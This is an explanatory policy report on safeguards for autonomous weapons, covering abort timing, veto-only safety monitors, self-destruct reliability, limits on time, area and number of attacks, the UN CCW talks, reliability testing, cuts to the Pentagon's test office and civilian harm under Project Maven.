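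The simplest remedy is to keep a supervisor beside the weapon. Sailors on a ship can watch its gun and switch it off without a radio link. The 2012 directive's exemption for defensive weapons fitted this arrangement because it covered local defence of crewed bases and platforms.

In 2023 the department extended the exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon may be away from the base it protects. Breaking Defense, an American trade publication, reads this to mean that the weapon may still fire when the network has failed and no supervisor is on site. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but the system could also kill people by mistake, as Patriot did in 2003. The directive does not say so explicitly. It exempts such weapons from senior review only if they are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can step in and end an attack, even after a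 failure. A distant operator whose network is down can't do that, so a weapon with no other supervisor arguably no longer fits the exemption.

The department also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and target only equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher quoted by Breaking Defense, observed that in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as "defending" its platform. Limiting targets to equipment also protects people less than it seems to because, as the article notes, enemy tanks usually have people in them. The argument from self-defence is much weaker for these weapons, since if the gun on an empty vehicle holds fire when its link fails, the direct loss is usually a machine.

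## Abort, self-destruction and limits on time and area

Aborting an attack takes time, and a weapon that has aborted is still in the air carrying its explosive. An abort, whether ordered by an operator or triggered by a lost-link policy, protects people only if the weapon can still turn away and reach a place where it will do no harm.

### The last moment to abort

An operator's command, an automatic check or an expired time limit can trigger an abort. The weapon's software then withdraws permission to attack, keeps the warhead from detonating if it still can, steers away from the target and heads for a place that planners chose before launch. Disabling the warhead comes before steering away because a weapon that swerves past a bus with a live warhead could still hit the house behind it and explode. Many fuzes cannot return to a safe state once armed, so a weapon that arms late in its flight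 can abort harmlessly for longer.

After a certain point an abort cannot succeed. If a person triggers it, that point comes about

t = t_person + t_link + √(2s/a)

before impact, where t_person is the time the operator needs to notice the problem and react, t_link is the combined delay of the video and the command, s is the distance by which the weapon has to miss, and a is its sideways acceleration. The square root is the time the weapon needs to move sideways by s.

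Suppose the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react, the link adds half a second, and the weapon has to miss by 30 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres per second with a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s² needs about 4.4 seconds in total, so the last chance to abort comes about 130 metres from the target. A missile that is ten times as fast and can turn ten times as hard needs 2.8 seconds, so its last chance comes about 830 metres from the target.

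At 130 metres, a camera with a 60-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide shows a person's shoulders as about four pixels across. The operator may not see a driver's raised hands until it is too late to act. An automatic check on board removes the two seconds of delay from the operator and the data link, which moves the last point at which the missile can abort from 830 metres from the target to about 230.

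An ordinary artillery shell cannot abort at all, so even a late chance is an advantage over much of what armies already fire.

### A monitor that can veto but not authorise

A safety monitor is a small program, preferably on its own computer, that checks each proposed attack against a few simple rules. It can veto an attack but never authorise one. The weapon attacks only if the recogniser's probability is above the engagement threshold and the monitor has not vetoed the attack. Adding a monitor can therefore make a weapon pass up more valid targets, but it can't make the weapon attack anything it would otherwise have left alone. If the monitor crashes, the weapon has to treat the lack of a response as a veto.

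The rules might check whether the weapon is inside its permitted area, has time left, has attacks left, and has a working sensor, and whether the object is roughly the right size for its label. Five yes-or-no rules have only 32 combinations of answers, so testers can try them all.

Short programs also contain fewer errors. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. At the lower rates, a 2,000-line monitor would contain at most about one error, while a million lines of recognition and flight software would contain 100 to 500.

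How much the monitor helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the recogniser. Let e be the recogniser's error rate, m the share of ordinary errors that the monitor misses, and β the share of errors that blind both. The share of cases in which an error gets through is

e · [β + (1 − β) · m].

Suppose the recogniser errs in 1% of cases and the monitor misses a tenth of the errors it is able to detect. If it is able to detect all of them, the error rate falls to 0.1%. If half the errors have causes that also make the monitor fail, the rate falls only to 0.55%. A monitor that caught every error in the other half would lower it only to 0.5%, whereas cutting the shared errors from a half to a quarter would lower it to about 0.33%. A monitor with a different kind of sensor is therefore more useful than a more accurate one that examines the same image.

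Parts that seem unrelated to recognition can cause shared failures. Scharre reports that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their on-board computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. A monitor that took its time and position from the main computer would have failed too.

A monitor's simplicity also limits what it can catch. For example, a combine harvester of about the right size, inside the permitted area, passes every rule listed above. The monitor's mistaken vetoes lower the detection rate, as a human supervisor's do.

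The greater risk may be that having a monitor makes people less careful. Developers might accept a cheaper recogniser that errs in 5% of cases. If half of those errors still occur in conditions that defeat both the recogniser and the monitor, and the monitor misses a tenth of the rest, errors go uncaught in 2.75% of cases, which is a higher rate than the original weapon had with no monitor.

### Where the weapon goes

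Most attack weapons can't land the way a drone with wheels or a parachute can, so an aborted or unsuccessful flight has to end in a crash, an explosion or the weapon automatically disabling itself.

Users of the original version of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile with a radar seeker, set the area in which it may search for vehicles. If it finds no target there, it self-destructs, which prevents it from flying on and attacking a lorry in the next village. The explosion usually happens over or near the search area, so the area has to be one where falling fragments are acceptable.

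Amended Protocol II, a 1996 revision of the international rules on landmines, distinguishes self-destruction from two quieter mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What happens | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | The weapon blows itself up | Blast and fragments wherever it happens to be; a live weapon if the mechanism fails |
| Self-deactivation | An essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good | The weapon stays active until then, and its explosive remains afterwards |
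| Self-neutralisation | An automatic mechanism makes the weapon inoperable | The explosive remains, and a passer-by can't see whether the mechanism worked |

An "inoperable" munition can still be dangerous to pick up. In *M85*, a study of a small Israeli bomb, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) describe tests in which unarmed duds became armed and then exploded under forces comparable to those of rough handling or transport. They therefore reject the label "non-hazardous dud".

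The least harmful mechanism therefore depends on where the weapon is. Self-destruction is suitable over an empty field because it removes the explosive permanently. It may kill someone immediately over a city, where a weapon that comes down inoperable gives people time to keep away. Armies have a further reason to prefer self-destruction, because the enemy can extract software from an intact weapon, as with the readable module from Zaporizhzhia.

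### How well self-destruction has worked

Amended Protocol II requires that no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10% fail to destroy themselves, the back-up must deactivate 99 in every 100 of those.

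A battery makes these limits easier to meet. If a mine needs electricity both to destroy itself and to fire, a dead battery disables both functions. This is the safer way to fail, although the explosive remains in the ground. The limits are design requirements, however, and don't show how mines have performed in war.

The use of the M85 bomb in war provides some discouraging evidence. An artillery shell opens in the air and releases 49 of these bombs, each weighing about 300 grams. Each has a fuze that should detonate it on impact and a back-up delay that should destroy it if the impact fuze fails. Armies that stockpiled the M85 said tests showed a failure rate below 1%. British commanders in Iraq assumed a rate of 0.74% in 2003, when their guns fired 102,802 of them.

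Israel used M85s in southern Lebanon in 2006. King and colleagues examined six strike sites in detail and established firm failure rates at three of them, of at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. At another site they found 20 unexploded M85s in a 50-by-50-metre square. A 1% failure rate would have left that many only if about 40 shells had landed on the same small target, and the ground showed no sign of that.

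Clearance teams had reported the sites because they contained unexploded bombs, so the sample omits any place where every M85 worked. But this can explain little of the gap. If each bomb had a 1% chance of failing, only about one shell in 7,500 would leave five or more duds. The researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered their figures. They considered the conditions favourable: fairly new ammunition, hard ground and gun crews who were not under fire.

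The M85 still did better than the older American-made bombs without self-destruct devices that Israel used in the same war. The mine-clearance centre in southern Lebanon put the combined failure rate of all types at about 25%. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the M85's advantage came from the self-destruct device and how much from its design, age or storage.

They could often tell why the back-up had failed. Many duds were damaged before they could arm, because the shell crushed the fuze as it pushed the bombs out, spinning too fast broke a part, or a neighbouring bomb struck them. A bomb that never arms can't explode by either route, so one fault disabled both the impact fuze and the back-up. The formula for monitors also applies here. Suppose that the impact fuze failed 15% of the time (an invented figure) and the back-up missed a tenth of the failures that didn't also disable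 it. With no shared faults, 1.5% of the bombs would be duds. For 10% to be duds, about 63% of the impact fuze's failures would have to disable the back-up too.

Tests had given little warning, partly because testers fired the bombs at hard ground, where the impact fuze usually works and the self-destruct device is rarely needed.

A low failure rate can also leave many unexploded bombs. About four million small bombs of all types fell on southern Lebanon, so a 1% failure rate would have left 40,000 unexploded. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re Release* still rejects the claim that any such bomb can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat, and warns that complex self-destruct mechanisms can make duds less predictable for clearance workers. The organisation, which published the M85 study, supports the ban on cluster munitions, but one of the study's three authors was chief scientist of Norway's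 defence research establishment.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts only weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms, detect and engage a single target, and have both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. Its negotiators did not adopt a maximum failure rate.

The M85's 10% failure rate doesn't apply to drones, which aren't fired from rifled gun barrels and often have electric fuzes. But a single fault can still disable both a drone and its self-destruct mechanism. For example, a crash that cuts the drone's wiring may disable the circuit that was supposed to destroy it.

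### Limits that hold when recognition fails

Neither an abort nor a monitor helps if the error goes undetected. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, what it may attack and how many times are meant for that case. They cap the harm the weapon can do while its recogniser is wrong, though they don't make the recogniser more accurate.

Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty seeker, and it mistook a friendly or civilian radar for an enemy one every five hours of flight on average, the chance of a wrongful attack would be about 1.5% for the HARM and 39% for the Harpy. The real difference would be larger, because the HARM also searches a much smaller area.

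Each of these weapons can attack only once. Scharre imagines a drone with the same seeker and several missiles that could keep attacking the wrong radars until it ran out of missiles. One weapon can make no more wrongful attacks than the number of attacks it may make or the number of look-alikes it meets within its permitted area and time, whichever is smaller.

A limit on target types relies on the same recogniser that may have failed, so "tanks only" does not protect a tractor that the software labels as a tank. It helps mainly by restricting the weapon to targets that few civilian objects resemble. Time and area limits work even if the recogniser labels everything as a tank. A time limit needs only a clock, but an area limit needs correct navigation, which an enemy may be jamming.

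Physical limits are the hardest to break. A missile that can fly for only four and a half minutes can't search for an hour, whatever its software does, and a munition with one warhead can't attack twice. A software limit on a drone with six hours of fuel may work just as well until a fault disables it or an officer who wants more targets removes it.

All these limits have drawbacks. A weapon that may search for ten minutes will find fewer real targets than one that may search for two hours, so a commander may have to launch more weapons to compensate. Such limits also do not make the targets within them lawful, as the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia shows.

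### One error in many weapons

Capping each weapon does not cap the total damage. Scharre's main argument is that armies have to add up the damage that all weapons of a type could do at once, because identical weapons share the same flaw. People make mistakes too, but he considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake in the same way.

The average number of mistakes may not show whether errors are independent or shared. Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons, each with a 1% chance of a wrongful attack in a day. If the errors are independent, about ten weapons attack wrongly each day, and rarely more than 20. If all the errors come from one shared flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing each day, the average is still ten, but on most days no weapon attacks wrongly and on about one day in a hundred all 1,000 do.

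The harm from a recognition error depends on how soon someone stops the weapons. In a hypothetical case, 50 drones carry four missiles each and share a flaw that makes them attack every lorry of one common model. Each drone meets six such lorries an hour. If headquarters notices after 20 minutes and can still reach the drones, it can stop them after 100 wrongful attacks. After 40 minutes, they have made 200 and have no missiles left. Limiting each drone to one attack until a person has checked that attack would hold the total to 50.

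Launching in stages would reduce the number of wrongful attacks further. If five drones went first and the rest waited until someone had examined what they hit, a flaw that was immediately apparent would cause five wrongful attacks under the same limit. Scharre writes that Harpy operators who learn of a mistake can stop launching more, but may be unable to recall those already in the air, which can keep searching for hours.

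His contrast between people and machines is somewhat too strong, since the three Patriot teams all made the same mistake in 2003. When he wrote, he could still say that autonomous weapons generally did not exist. His argument is more pressing now, because armies that buy cheap drones by the thousand are likely to put the same recogniser in all of them.

### Limits in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty to which Amended Protocol II belongs. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts drafted "elements" of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains clauses on most of the safeguards described above. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

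According to that text, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

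Because the clause says "and/or", a weapon that nobody can call back would satisfy it if it had a self-destruct device. The text also sets no maximum failure rate and does not define the three mechanisms, so a device as unreliable as the M85's would count. Amended Protocol II is far stricter about scattered mines than this draft was about weapons that search for their targets.

By July 2026, the draft no longer contained the limit to military objects. The ICRC asked for the limit to be restored, worded as "military objectives by nature", and also asked for its proposed ban on weapons that target people. It otherwise urged governments to keep the draft, including the detailed measures on human control and a separate requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

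The experts adopted their final report in September, after further cuts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text lost its requirement of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, its references to design and development, and its reference to ethics. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for these removals. The final report still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply.

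Removing design and development weakens these safeguards in particular, because developers decide at that stage whether a weapon will have an abort, a monitor or a self-destruct device. A commander who receives a weapon without them can only choose not to use it.

The chair presented the result to governments the following week. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, he calls it "a monumental result" and says it specifies how people are to exercise control. He doesn't list the measures, so his summary doesn't show whether the clause on deactivation survived.

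The report also describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that, "operating together", can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the session that a weapon limited to a class of targets still fits this description unless people have chosen the particular group themselves, for example one formation. This is close to the American distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

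EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), another article by Sari, points out that "operating together" covers loose networks in which one sensor finds a target, a second confirms it and any of several weapons attacks it. The parts that make up "the system" can then change from one attack to the next. This is a practical problem for limits on use, because a cap of four attacks per system would allow 50 networked drones four attacks in total if they count as one system, but 200 if they count as 50.

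### No mandate for a treaty

Most governments that took a position wanted to turn the experts' text into binding law. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiations. By November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Austria argued in September that more talks without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way.

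Russia said in September that existing law applies in full to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. It also said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Türkiye joined the consensus in September only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. It opposed using the group's work as a step towards a treaty.

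Britain and China took less definite positions at the September meeting. Both welcomed the experts' report and wanted the work to continue by consensus. China supported developing rules under the convention, and Britain asked for a way forward with broad support, but neither called for a binding treaty there.

Both sides accept that the existing law applies but disagree about whether it is specific enough. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but it does not specify how many hours a weapon may search, how many attacks it may make before a person checks the results, or whether it must be able to abort. One army could set a limit of ten minutes and another a limit of ten hours, and both could believe they were complying. That supports Austria's point about diverging national rules.

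A treaty limit that exists only in software would be hard for outsiders to check. King and colleagues objected to a maximum failure rate for cluster munitions for a similar reason: they thought nobody could accurately verify it. Limits built into the hardware, such as a single warhead or a short range, would be easier to inspect.

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the last night. Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the closed meeting relies partly on corridor conversations between delegates. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected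 to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the draft contained neither phrase and used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate".

The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. Whether it will be binding won't be settled until the end of that work. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted.

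The same consensus rule will apply in 2028, so any of the 128 parties can block a binding text then too. Løvold concludes that governments that want one will have to pursue it outside the CCW, which Russia has said would be counterproductive. Supporters of the ban on cluster munitions took that route, and more than 90 countries joined talks that produced a treaty within two years. But Russia, the United States and Israel never joined the treaty, and Lithuania gave notice in 2024 that it would leave.

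## Testing reliability before and during use

The safeguards described so far depend on knowing how often the recogniser is wrong. An engagement threshold of 0.99 means little if nobody has measured whether objects scored at 0.99 are nearly always real targets. Tests can measure this, but it takes surprisingly many trials to establish that an error rate is very low.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers show a recogniser n civilian vehicles and it raises no false alarms. If its true false alarm rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

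(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials. On the earlier road, where one vehicle in 100 was military, the recogniser could raise only about one false alarm per 10,000 civilian vehicles for 99% of its flags to be right. To show that it meets this limit, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. Military vehicles in the test don't count towards that total because they can't cause a false alarm.

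If the recogniser makes mistakes during the test, the requirement grows:

| Errors in the test | Upper limit on the error rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

A good recogniser can easily fail a test that requires 3,000 trials without an error. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing. A bad recogniser can also pass if its developers submit enough versions. With ten versions, each with a true error rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Anyone judging a test result therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

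### What a clean result covers

The rule requires independent trials, and 3,000 images often provide far fewer than 3,000 of them. Suppose the images show only 30 vehicles, 100 times each, and the recogniser's readings of the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5. By the earlier formula for repeated looks, the images are equivalent to roughly 60 independent trials, so the limit rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

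The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 30 of 3,000 independent trials took place in fog, an error-free result rules out only error rates above about 10% in fog. A recogniser that errs in 5% of foggy cases would pass all 30 trials about one time in five. The overall figure of 0.1% would then be far too low for a force that often fights in fog.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three viewing angles make 60 combinations, and running 3,000 trials of each would take 180,000 trials. Testers can reduce the number by assuming that some conditions don't affect each other, but recognisers often fail under unexpected combinations of conditions. Testers also can't run trials with decoys that the enemy has not yet invented.

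### Live trials and simulation

Live trials are few because each one needs a range, a crew, an aircraft and realistic targets, and sometimes destroys the weapon. If a trial cost $50,000, 3,000 of them would cost $150 million. Testers may not be able to get the enemy's newest vehicles, and they can't fire at a street with people on it. But they can fly the sensor over traffic without a warhead and record what the software would have attacked. This lets them test recognition many more times, though not the whole attack.

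Simulation allows testers to vary one condition at a time, repeat rare events and cause failures safely. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions, calls for simulation in "infrequent and dangerous conditions" and to complement live data. The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), says testers must use live data to validate digital models.

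The rule of three also limits that validation. Suppose a simulator gives an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and 100 live trials produce no errors. This result fits the simulator's figure, but also a true rate of nearly 3%. A better check is to compare simulated and live error rates where errors are common, such as at steep viewing angles. If the simulator predicts 30% errors there and live trials produce 10%, testers know the simulator is wrong. If the figures agree, testers have some reason to trust the simulator elsewhere, although it may still lack whatever causes the rare errors.

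Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the UN expert group, argues that realistic simulations can indicate only how "simpler, deterministic" autonomous weapons will behave. The warning about complex systems is sound, but determinism is the wrong criterion, because a trained network that no longer changes normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. That answer may still depend on details that the simulator leaves out, such as the texture of the grass in the MSTAR radar images. Simulation is therefore good for finding errors but much weaker as proof that none remain.

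### Why retraining reopens the question

Retraining changes many of a network's internal numbers at once. An update that teaches it to recognise a new rocket launcher may also make it mistake a crane for one, even if the old version never did. Strictly, the 3,000 error-free trials are evidence only about the version tested.

The manual points out that training can produce different models from the same data. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a smaller computer. Testers can run a new version of a model on recordings from earlier trials, which takes few resources and catches many new faults. But if developers see which recordings it fails on, they can adjust it until it passes, and the test then measures little beyond performance on those recordings.

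The manual's remedy is to test on a separate set of data that developers never see. The set must resemble the conditions of use, include examples unlike the training data, and grow over time. It may contain synthetic images, which are useful for rare cases but can have the same faults as synthetic images used in training.

An army that updates its recogniser every month and wants to show each time that its error rate is below 0.1% would need 36,000 trials a year without an error. It will probably accept a weaker guarantee for small updates. This is reasonable if the update is easy to reverse and the first weapons to receive it operate under tight restrictions, but the error rate of the version in use is then partly a guess.

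### The Air Force recogniser

A system that performs well under one set of conditions may perform poorly under another. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles, which US Air Force general Daniel Simpson disclosed in December 2021. The program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent".

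According to Simpson, the 90% in the headline was the program's confidence on the new data, not its measured accuracy. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A longer test with the first sensor would not have revealed the problem, because it would still have lacked the view from above.

The disclosure is a useful warning, but the measurement is weak. The article doesn't give the number of images, the classes, or how the Air Force calculated the program's confidence. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the result can't show which change mattered most. Later accounts have repeated the story without adding data. A Military Times account describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although the original report described only a test with a second sensor.

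The same article gives figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in surveillance images. They come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Unlike the Air Force disclosure, these figures compare the system with people. But they combine different kinds of error, so they don't show how often Maven mistook a civilian object for a military one.

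Shaya's radar experiments and *ATRNet-STAR* provide better evidence about the mechanism, because they varied the viewing angle separately from other conditions. The Air Force saw a similar loss of accuracy in its own software, even though the software's confidence was high.

### Weapons reviews and operational tests

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no maximum error rate, prescribes no test and does not require governments to publish the result. A lawyer conducting the review therefore depends on what the testers measured. If they tested the weapon only in open desert, the lawyer has little basis for approving its use in a town.

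The United States, which has not joined the protocol, reviews the legality of weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Many small updates, each too minor to trigger a review, could therefore add up to a very different recogniser.

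Outsiders can't tell how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which congressional researchers said they knew of no weapon that had gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

Operational testing checks whether a weapon works with its real users in realistic conditions. The manual requires testers to examine the people and the machine together, including whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Such a test would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003. Testers must also attack the software, for example by poisoning its training data or trying to evade recognition, and measure how closely the test data resemble both the training data and the conditions where the weapon will be used.

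The required measures include precision, the share of the software's positive reports that are correct. As the earlier road examples showed, this figure holds only for the mix of objects in the test.

The manual leaves the pass mark to each weapons programme. According to a National Academies study for the US Air Force, how much testing is enough also depends as much on the user as on developers and testers, and users will compare an AI system with whatever they had before it. For a weapon, that comparison can hide a problem if the new system misses far fewer targets than the old one but attacks civilians far more often.

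### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

DOT&E oversees operational testing across the American armed forces. Directive 3000.09 also gives it tasks specific to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including overseeing standards for their operational tests, evaluating whether the weapons under its oversight have met those standards, and setting standards for collecting data after weapons enter service.

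On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and told officials to end its contractor support within seven days. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that hampered the rapid deployment of weapons. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year. The department also said the change would give the services and commands "greater trust", MeriTalk reported.

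*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the decision was also partly triggered by the office's plan to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, a missile-defence project.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records the effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian positions | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
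| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

The cuts do not fully explain the shorter list, because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian position rose from about three to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

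Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and that staff described gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

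GAO identified a risk but no case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault. Outsiders would find it hard to discover such a case. Defense News (2026) reported in August that the office had removed its public reports from its website, and the department cited operational security. The watchdog group POGO found the annual reports still online but unlinked, and republished them. In a letter that month, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the department had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

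### Hits and correct identifications

War provides far more trials of a weapon than any test range, but the figures that armies and manufacturers publish often don't measure whether targets were identified correctly. A hit rate is the share of weapons that strike what they were aimed at, even if the operator or the software mistook the target for something else, so a drone that strikes a school bus misidentified as a troop carrier counts as a hit.

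The reported gains from terminal guidance in Ukraine are in hit rate, which doesn't measure whether pilots chose the right vehicles. Bondar, the CSIS researcher, estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That improvement is plausible because jamming often cuts the link near the target. The Ukrainian manufacturers that spoke to Military Times all said they leave the final decision to strike to an operator.

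Suppose pilots send 200 drones at vehicles they believe to be military, and 20 of the vehicles are civilian. At a hit rate of 15%, the drones hit 27 military vehicles and three civilian ones. If better guidance raises the hit rate to 75%, they hit 135 military vehicles and 15 civilian ones. One in ten hits is still a misidentification, but the drones hit five times as many civilian vehicles. If the army instead used the better guidance to hit the same 27 military vehicles with only 40 drones, it would hit three civilian ones, as before. The effect on civilians depends on whether better guidance leads to fewer launches or to more destroyed vehicles.

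In a case from Syria, software likewise detected a vehicle correctly, but that did not establish who was inside. In October 2019, during the American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

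### Project Maven in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* is mainly about Somalia. Shabibi wrote it for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and published it with The Intercept in November 2026. It compares alleged American strikes in the two years before and after Maven reached the country in December 2017, a date from Katrina Manson's book on the programme. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row is derived from the first two.

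| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore came from the increase in strikes, and the other 19 came from the higher number of deaths per strike.

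The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could also be due to chance. If the underlying rate had not changed and the strikes were independent, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur roughly one time in four.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Around the same time, officers lower in the chain of command gained the authority to approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

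Maven may still have contributed. It was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks, so success would likely mean more strikes. Its first models also performed poorly in unfamiliar conditions. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that their detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain and sometimes below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

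The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody can compare strikes that relied on Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not. The Intercept's article calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. The data don't show whether Maven made strikes safer or more dangerous for civilians. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, says its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

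The counts are uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (February 2020) reported that Airwars had found between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. The new analysis has a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars has either added cases or changed how it counts. If it learned more about the later strikes than the earlier ones, that could account for part of the increase.

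US Africa Command's official count in 2020 was two. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. A comparison for the current, much heavier campaign will therefore have even less official data.

### Why errors go uncounted

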